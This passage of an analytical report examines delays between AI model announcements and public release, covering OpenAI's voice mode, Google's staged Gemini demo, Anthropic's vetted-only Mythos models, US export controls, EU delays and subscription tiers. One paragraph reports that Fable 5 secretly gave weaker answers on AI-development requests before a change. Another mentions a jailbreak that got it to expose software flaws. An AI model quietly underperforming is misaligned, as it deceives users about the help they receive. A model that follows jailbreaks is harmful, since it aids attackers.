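Some people subscribed to ChatGPT Plus to get the new voice mode. When OpenAI postponed the test in June, they complained on Reddit and X that the company had misled them, and some claimed to have cancelled. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o Advanced Voice features* (2024) quoted a user who called the delay the "biggest rug pull in history" and accused OpenAI of dangling a product it did not have. Others predicted that the voice mode would be delayed like Sora, which was still unavailable to the public more than four months after its announcement.

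Their reading of the promise was reasonable, because OpenAI had mentioned early access for Plus subscribers in May and didn't make clear until June that the first test would include just a small group of them. Someone who subscribed on 13 May for the voice alone and kept paying would have made five payments totaling $100 before the general rollout began on 24 September.

The announcement of GPT-4o's voice mode led customers to buy earlier, not later as in the economic models, because the feature was to be added to a subscription already on sale. The subscription also limited the harm, since a disappointed customer could cancel after a month. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed or cancelled because of voice mode. Rivals offered some alternatives during the wait, including Google's Gemini Live and Moshi, which was weaker but openly available.

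### Google's edited video

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the most capable model in its new Gemini family, in December 2023 and released it about two months later, in February 2024. That gap was shorter than OpenAI's for either Sora or GPT-4o's voice mode. People remember the announcement mainly for the video "Hands-on with Gemini", in which the model appeared to watch live footage and chat about it aloud.

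No such conversation had taken place. According to Fortune (2023), a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Google added the spoken prompts afterwards.

Google had published some of this itself. Android Authority noted that the video's YouTube description mentioned reduced delays and shortened answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reported that Google published a blog post at the same time showing how it had made the video. But the YouTube note was misleading. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* described reading it and taking the video for a real conversation that had been sped up. The correction then damaged Google's standing, and TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* raised doubts about how far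 the company had caught up with OpenAI.

The three demonstrations could mislead viewers in different ways. Sora did generate the February clips, but viewers could not tell how often it succeeded. GPT-4o was shown live, with its faults visible, and the main uncertainty was when people could use it. Google's video showed a way of interacting that Gemini did not yet offer, so viewers could wrongly believe the ability existed. A year later, ChatGPT subscribers could hold spoken conversations about live video, which was close to what Google had shown.

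### How far the reactions can be trusted

Perry's interview is good evidence that a demonstration can change a well-informed person's mind, because he described what he had believed before and after seeing it. It is weaker evidence that the demonstration stopped the expansion, because we can't tell from his account what he would have done in the same poor market without Sora.

His reaction wasn't typical either. GlobeSt found that most soundstage projects were going ahead at full speed in March 2024, a month after the clips appeared. Their owners could watch the same videos, but their decision to keep building made no headlines. The complaints about the voice mode are similarly weak evidence of how most people reacted. Tom's Guide and TechRadar quoted angry subscribers without counting them, and Willison based "a lot of people" on his own observation rather than a survey.

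Sora and the voice mode are also unusual cases, which people remember because they had to wait. OpenAI began releasing the text version of GPT-4o on the day it announced the model, so people had no delay to complain about.

Case reports are also much better at catching people who expect too much from an announcement than people who make the opposite error of assuming that the public models are the best in existence. Subscribers who expect too much find out when they open the app and may post complaints that journalists can quote, while the opposite error causes no such disappointment.

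## Models released only to vetted organisations

OpenAI held back Sora and GPT-4o's voice mode until it could offer them to its subscribers. In 2026, some developers announced models that they gave only to organisations they had vetted and did not plan to offer to the public. The best known is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic never released it to the public, but 63 days after announcing it, the company released a comparable model with safeguards against its most dangerous uses.

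### Claude Mythos Preview

An accidental data leak in March first revealed that Anthropic had a new, more powerful model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The release gap starts on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model, because a leak is not a statement by the developer.

Anthropic gave vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had already spent "the past few weeks" using the model to find flaws, and many partners had used it for several weeks too. The announcement named 12 organisations, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Customers of Amazon's cloud service could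 not apply for access there. Instead, Amazon would contact the organisations on an initial list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Anthropic published a 244-page system card with the announcement. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling commercially, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

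Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted to let its users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less capable model.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the company had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release, but Anthropic made that release a week later. It has since disclosed that it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work was probably well advanced when it published the statement. A forecaster who relied on the statement would have expected a much longer wait.

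### How the capability reached the public

On 9 June Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice.

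Anthropic built the classifiers to catch requests about cyberattacks, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). In the company's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. The classifiers also catch harmless requests because Anthropic set them to block uncertain cases. More than 95% of early sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, but that figure covers all users, and a biologist or security researcher would trigger the classifiers far more often.

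Fable 5 had another limit at launch. When users asked for help with building advanced AI, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Researchers and developers protested, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic then changed the limit so that the model openly refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model.

Anthropic has continued to release models in pairs. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), it released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September. The next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest pair as one underlying model, and both versions cost the same. They perform almost identically on tasks where the safeguards seldom intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable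 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

The public version, Fable 5.2, still does not help with attacking computer systems, or with much legitimate security and biology work that looks similar. In most applications, flagged security questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists who need more help can apply to separate verification programmes. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that a company doing general software work has no way to get access to Mythos 5.2.

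Anthropic's own test results show how much these safeguards now matter compared with the choice of model:

| Test | Mythos 5.1, vetted users only | Opus 5.5, on general sale, with its safeguards off | Mythos 5.2, vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

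Anyone can buy Opus 5.5, and without its safeguards it beats the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. Restricting only the Mythos models would therefore no longer keep these abilities from the public. Accordingly, Anthropic's programme for security teams, which has offered three levels of access since 6 October, gives approved users fewer blocks on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on the Mythos models.

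### The length of the gap

The release gap for Mythos Preview depends on what counts as releasing it.

| What counts as the release | Date | Days from the 7 April announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview itself goes on general sale | Never | No end |
| The public can first buy a comparable model, Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Fable 5 returns after the government's export controls | 1 July 2026 | 85 |

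The public waited 63 days for a model as good as Mythos Preview at programming and office work. Anthropic told its partners that they would find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 for most purposes. The public still has no access to a model with comparable ability in cyberattacks. The choice of release date also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving, since the same jump in ability can be dated to April or to June.

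The capability lag, which can also end when a rival releases a comparable model, varies even more. It was almost zero on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 94.3%, against 94.5% for Mythos Preview. In cybersecurity it may have been 93 days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called that model "competitive with Mythos Preview" on a test of exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July. The 93-day figure relies on one test, which OpenAI ran itself, and the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards that block some of what the test measures.

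Besides fear of misuse, a shortage of computing power could explain part of the delay between April and June. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost participants two and a half times as much as Fable 5 later did, which suggests that Mythos Preview took a lot of computing power to run. Anthropic was also short of capacity in June. It included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity.

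The cost of running Mythos 5 cannot explain why it stayed restricted. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model at the same price, so they should cost about the same to run. They differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic sold Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to everyone. Few release decisions make it this easy to separate the possible reasons for a restriction.

### OpenAI's restricted models

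OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 when it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the variant would not go to the general public, as Hart (2026) reported for The Verge. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) dates the variant's limited preview to 7 May.

OpenAI then had three levels of access, according to Claw Times. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, so it would help them review code or analyse malicious software. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for defenders of critical infrastructure, who may need to attack their own systems to test them. OpenAI also reserved GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, for approved organisations.

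The release gap for GPT-5.5-Cyber has no end date either, but the public missed less than it did with Mythos Preview. Anyone could already use the underlying model, and the variant mainly refused fewer risky requests. Most people could not use Mythos Preview at all between April and June, even for routine tasks.

### Delays caused by the US government

Until June 2026, developers decided who could use these models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a way for developers to show the government their most advanced models early. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing" (quoted in NOTUS).

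The government gets a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). A May draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. This period does not lengthen the gap between announcement and general availability if the developer announces the model on the day its partners get it, because the government's access comes before the announcement. However, the public may then learn that the model exists up to a month later than it otherwise would.

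On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power by applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

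The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. Most of what is publicly known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor. The government's letter did not give details of its concern.

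On 26 June the government let a first group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, the group numbered more than 100, and the administration had not publicly detailed how it was choosing them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline, while foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions.

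The shutdown interrupted access after release, so it was not a release gap in the usual sense, but it showed that general availability can end. A forecasting question about the best generally available model would have had different answers on 10 June and 20 June.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it first gave them to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had spent a month showing the model to officials and had not expected them to approve each customer. In its own post, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent names and officials gave feedback.

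GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July (Notebookcheck, 2026), a release gap of 13 days. The government may not have caused the whole delay, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the launch. It might have waited about as long anyway, perhaps with more customers in the preview.

Critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the delays. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or clear limits on state power. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another. Some European lawmakers called the ability to shut off the models a "kill switch". OpenAI replied that the arrangement was a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process, and that it should not become the default. Anthropic, which accepted more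 government control than OpenAI, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

### Arguments over vetted access

Anthropic argues that restricting access gives defenders time to repair flaws. A model that finds flaws helps whoever has it, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, attackers would have got it on the same day as the software's maintainers. By early June, the partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

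How much a head start helps depends on how many flaws people repair during it. When Anthropic announced the model, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. In June the company said the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing them. It also expected that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol 24 days later. The general release of Fable 5 did not end the head start, because its classifiers block this kind of work. A comparable model that anyone could download would end it, because users could remove the safeguards.

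Some observers saw the restriction as advertising. DeepLearning.AI compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and wrote that it had "elements of a publicity stunt", although it acknowledged that the caution might be justified. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is an effective way to advertise its abilities to customers. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, since it filed confidentially to go public about a week before it released Fable 5.

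However, Anthropic gave up two months of general sales and promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, though the credits probably cost it less than that because it sets the prices itself. Stronger evidence against a pure publicity motive is that it has kept the Mythos versions restricted. If it had wanted only publicity, it could have dropped the restriction once Fable 5 was on sale, instead of running verification programmes and annoying customers with false alarms. Publicity may still have been one of its motives. DeepLearning.AI itself later called it reasonable to have separate restricted and public versions while security teams continued their work.

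Unequal access is a harder problem. The first named partners were mostly large American companies, which could repair their own products months before a small competitor had heard of the flaws. Anthropic can answer that everyone who uses the partners' software benefits from the repairs, and that it included open-source projects. It also donated $4 million to organisations that support such projects. The June expansion brought in more countries and industries, and security teams have since been able to apply. But in June Anthropic had no clear timetable for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also still decides who qualifies, what the model costs and which requests it blocks.

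Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's claims about a model they cannot use. In April Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws but did not say how many of them anyone had confirmed. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its descriptions of the flaws. When Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text has not changed since April. The hash does not show whether the flaw was serious, which readers can judge only once the details are out.

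Some of the evidence is already public. Anthropic described a few flaws that maintainers had repaired, including one that had gone unfixed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Fable 5 then let the public test the underlying model on ordinary work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its general index, four points ahead of the next model, even though some requests went to Opus 4.8. That result supports Anthropic's claims about general ability but provides little evidence about hacking, which the public version blocks. Comparisons between developers are even harder. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber on the same cyber benchmark, but notes that each company's scores come from different tasks.

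## Waitlists, region limits and subscription tiers

Most frontier models, unlike Claude Mythos Preview, eventually go on general sale, but people get them at different times depending on where they live, whether they have to join a waitlist and how much they pay each month. Most of these differences don't affect whether a model or feature counts as generally available. A feature that comes only with a $200 plan counts because anyone can buy the plan. A model that Europeans cannot use also counts, as long as its developer leaves Europe off the list of supported regions. In both cases, the release gap can be zero even though most people are still waiting for access.

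### Delays in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often large language models released in the United States arrived later in the EU and the UK, or never arrived there. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026.

Regional delay differs from the release gap because it starts at the American release rather than the announcement. A model announced in January and sold everywhere from June has a release gap of five months but no regional delay.

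| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the model ranked first at the time | 71 days, for the web app of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases, which is close to the sum of 11% and 7% of 375, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. The percentages also weight every release equally, whether it was a company's best model or a small one that few people noticed.

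Regional delays almost disappear for the top-ranked models, which matter most to anyone judging the state of AI. British users never had to wait for the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. EU users waited once, in 2024, for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic gave European developers immediate access through its API but took another 71 days to offer the model in its web app.

Delays have also become rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggested that this was because companies had built up their compliance departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots. It thought American security policy, including the export controls of June 2026, might now be the greater obstacle for Europeans.

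In the autumn Europeans had to wait again, this time for AI agents. In late September OpenAI introduced Dots, assistants that keep working on a task after the user closes the app, but left out the EU. It extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland on 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta launched a similar assistant, Muse, on 8 September, and Anthropic followed with a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that neither had reached European consumers by early December. Because these products are built on top of models, a count of model releases could show no delays in a year when Europeans waited months for the most talked-about new products.

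### Law or lobbying

GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. They named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases and other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, in nine, leaving three in neither group. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text-only models, which would fit a concern about personal data, since faces and voices can identify people.

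The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws because both use versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. GovAI cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

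Companies have blamed several laws for their delays. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported that many European policymakers did not believe the companies and thought they were holding products back to make a political point and undermine the new rules. The companies replied that they were only being prudent.

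GovAI's attributions cannot settle this dispute on their own. Much of the public evidence about a company's reasons comes from the company, so GovAI could easily classify a delay as regulatory when the company had blamed the GDPR for tactical reasons. Journalists face the same difficulty. Fortune (2025) called Sora the latest casualty of European regulation, although OpenAI was so short of computing power at launch that it closed sign-ups within hours.

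Regulators' actions are better evidence because they don't depend on the companies' word. In 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. In May 2024 Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they objected. Meta paused this plan when the same regulator said the plan violated the GDPR.

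The timing also counts against a political motive. According to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus in mid-2026, a package meant to make data rules more workable for AI developers. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models was about to begin. A company that wanted to pressure lawmakers had good reason to withhold a model that spring, and none of the four did. British users had also faced delays, though withholding a model from them puts little pressure on EU lawmakers.

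Withholding a model from Europe for ten weeks after its release elsewhere would also be an expensive protest. Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes on the American restrictions, pointed out that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up.

That argument is weakest for Meta, which let people download its Llama models for free and so lost little revenue by withholding them. Meta also had the highest rate of delays. In 2024 it decided not to launch its multimodal Llama model in Europe, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". That September it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, calling for clearer rules. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

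But Meta also had an unusually serious legal problem, because it wanted to train on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. It complained that European authorities had stopped it from using public data that Google and OpenAI had been able to use, as Space War reported. Its record fits either explanation, and both could be true. When the law is unclear, a company has to either launch and risk a fine or wait, and it may be more willing to wait if the delay helps its lobbying. Regulation is probably the main reason for the other three companies' delays, as GovAI concluded.

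Whether the delays did much harm depends partly on their length. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who had led work on the GDPR, expected products to arrive perhaps "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". Claude 3 Opus arrived within that range. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, took nine months to reach the first EU countries, and Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram took 18 months. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb responded that developers are responsible for making products that protect their customers' safety and privacy. On that view, a delay can mean the rules are working. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, asked only that policymakers consider late access when they design and apply the rules.

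### From waitlists to price plans

AI companies used to ration access to new models with waitlists. OpenAI announced an API for GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 and admitted developers from a waitlist until 18 November 2021, 525 days later. It announced DALL-E 2, an image generator, on 6 April 2022 and dropped the waitlist on 28 September, after 175 days. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, a rival that anyone could download, five weeks before the DALL-E 2 waitlist ended. Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023 and ended the waitlist on 4 May, after 86 days. The Bing waitlist was also a form of marketing, because people could move up it by making Microsoft's products the default on their computers.

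When OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, Microsoft revealed that the new Bing already ran on it. People who got into Bing early had been using GPT-4 for up to five weeks without knowing it.

Developers have since replaced much of this rationing with subscription plans. A feature offered on a paid plan counts as released on its first day, while one with a waitlist doesn't count until the list ends. This shift shortens the measured gap even if most people wait just as long. Comparing DALL-E 2's 175 days with the zero days of a feature on a $200 plan would therefore exaggerate how much faster developers have become.

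Even with subscription plans, companies sometimes still choose which users get access first. OpenAI tested Dots, its always-on AI agents, with a chosen group of Plus subscribers in November 2026 before opening them to everyone on the plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Vetted access now serves the waitlist's other purpose of keeping out people who might misuse a model.

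### Features that reach the most expensive plan first

| Feature | First plan, monthly price | Start | Cheaper plan | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports | ChatGPT Pro, $200 | 2 February 2025 | Plus, $20, on 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model | ChatGPT Pro, $200 | 27 February 2025 | Plus, $20, from 5 March 2025 | 6 |
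| Deep Think, a Google mode that uses more test-time compute | Google AI Ultra, $250 | 1 August 2025 | None by 4 December 2025, when Google released the next version, again to Ultra subscribers | More than 125 |
| Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents | ChatGPT Pro, from $100 | Late September 2026 | Plus, $20, on 2 December 2026 | About 65 |

OpenAI's waits between plans were short enough that few people had good reason to pay to avoid them. A Plus subscriber who wanted deep research 23 days early had to pay an extra $180 for one month of Pro. Free users got a lighter version on 24 April 2025, 81 days after the launch. Dots are still available only on paid plans.

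Scarce computing power explains this pattern well. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that only Pro subscribers could use Dots at first because Dots need a lot of computing power and a limited start would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI credited the December expansion to more efficient models. Competition may also have influenced the timing, since Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presented the expansion as a move against Meta's rival assistant. Computing power is a weaker explanation for why Europeans who already paid for Pro had to wait until the day Plus subscribers got access.

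A company can release a model to everyone and still limit its best version to one subscription tier. OpenAI made GPT-5 available to all ChatGPT users on 7 August 2025, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), only Pro subscribers got GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer and gives more accurate answers. As with o1, free users could not use the version with the best results.

### How few people used the better models

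Three days after GPT-5's release, Altman disclosed how many people used reasoning models, which, like o1, spend extra test-time compute before they answer. Willison (2025) quoted the figures:

| Share of users who used a reasoning model each day | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

Before GPT-5 came out, 93% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a given day, even though they had had access to one at no extra cost since the release of o1-preview eleven months earlier. ChatGPT started each conversation with GPT-4o, and subscribers who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu of confusingly named alternatives.

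By a rough calculation, reasoning models reached at most about 1.5% of all users on a given day before GPT-5 and about 8% afterwards, assuming that one user in twelve had a paid plan and that all paying users were Plus subscribers.

These are daily figures, so they do not show that just 1% of nonpaying users had ever queried a reasoning model before GPT-5, as Fast Company (2025) wrote. A person who used one every Monday would be counted on only one day in seven, so the share who had ever tried one was probably higher. GPT-5 was a combination of models, and ChatGPT now sent harder questions to a reasoning model automatically, so the increase does not mean that millions of people had changed their habits. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* predicted that GPT-5 would be tens of millions of people's first contact with OpenAI's reasoning models.

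On 11 December 2025, 126 days after the launch, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free and cheap Go plans to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that their default was now GPT-5.2 Instant. The Decoder suggested that part of the reason was that reasoning models often take minutes to answer and most people do not want to wait. OpenAI had already added a button that cuts the thinking short.

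Free users have since regained some of this. The Chinese news portal Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on their text chats, made GPT-5.6 Luna their default model and added a "Think" button for deeper reasoning. Luna is far stronger than any model they had a year earlier, but they again have to request the deeper reasoning themselves.

The number of paying users has grown, though by less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI reported 50 million paid plans among more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and more than 100 million among 1.2 billion in December. But the February figure covered only consumer plans, while the December figure also includes business plans (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). OpenAI has not disclosed the split between them (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers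 as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), so outsiders cannot tell how fast consumer subscriptions grew. On either count, more than nine in ten users do not pay.

### Why this leads people to underrate AI

People tend to judge AI by the version they have used, and most have used a free one in its default setting. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described two groups who were talking past each other. The first had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembered the silly mistakes. The second paid for the newest models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, where progress that year had been enormous. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his explanation that developers can train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. Computers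 can't check advice or prose for quality in this way, so progress there is slower and harder to see.

If Karpathy is right, buying a better plan would correct only part of the error. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and asks for recipes may notice little difference from the free version, and most requests are closer to recipes than to research. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's data from October 2026, practical advice made up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests, writing 21% and coding help only 4.6%. The coding share understates how many people program with AI, because many professionals have moved to separate tools such as Codex and Claude Code. Their move also means ordinary ChatGPT users see even less of what the models do best.

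ChatGPT's voice mode was particularly misleading. Willison (2026) noted that in April 2026 it still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era and gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. He thought this was hard for people to guess, because an AI they can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest one. Subscribers had waited 134 days for the feature in 2024, but by April 2026 it was one of the weakest ways to use ChatGPT.

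OpenAI uses the term "capability gap" for the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspected that the phrase was a way to avoid admitting that the product did not yet meet a clear need. He argued that if people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week and cannot think of anything else to do with it, it has not changed their lives. These users can fairly judge that ChatGPT is not very useful to them, and a stronger model might not change that. They would be mistaken only if they concluded that AI can do just as little for a programmer or a mathematician. Evans also expected advertising to help OpenAI pay for giving free users its most powerful models, which would reduce the difference between plans.

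The evidence for underrating is still indirect. Altman's figures describe what people used, not what they believed, and Karpathy described reactions he had seen online. A free user who reads the news may have an accurate idea of what frontier models can do.

People who never use a free plan can pick up the same error from research. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested how reliably models answer questions about Saudi and European data protection law, using only models that were free between 5 and 7 July 2026. This choice was sound because individuals, small companies and public offices in the region mostly rely on free and downloadable models. But anyone in the supported countries could have paid for Fable 5 that week, and a reader who remembers only the title could think the results apply to language models in general.

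## When the released model differs from the announced one

Even paying customers can get less than a developer announced, because the model it releases may not be the one it tested. The best-documented example is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was announced on 20 December 2024 and released 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. Within a week of the release, two outside organisations had published the released model's results on tests from the announcement. Such repeat tests are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the announced and released models, but with o3 the test settings changed along with the model.

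### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 gives a few solved examples on grids of coloured squares, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as a measure of how well AI systems generalise from a few examples to unfamiliar tasks. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, but the scores of OpenAI's models had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

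ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried o3 in December on 100 unpublished tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI chose two settings. o3 made 6 attempts at each task in the first and 1,024 in the second. Each attempt used roughly 55,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, in both settings, so the extra 12 points in the second came from more attempts rather than longer ones.

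In April, ARC Prize tested the released model on the same kind of private tasks and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Announced o3, low compute (6 attempts) | 75.7% | About $26 |
| Announced o3, high compute (1,024 attempts) | 87.5% | About $4,560 |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | $1.22, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |
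| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | $2.52, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |

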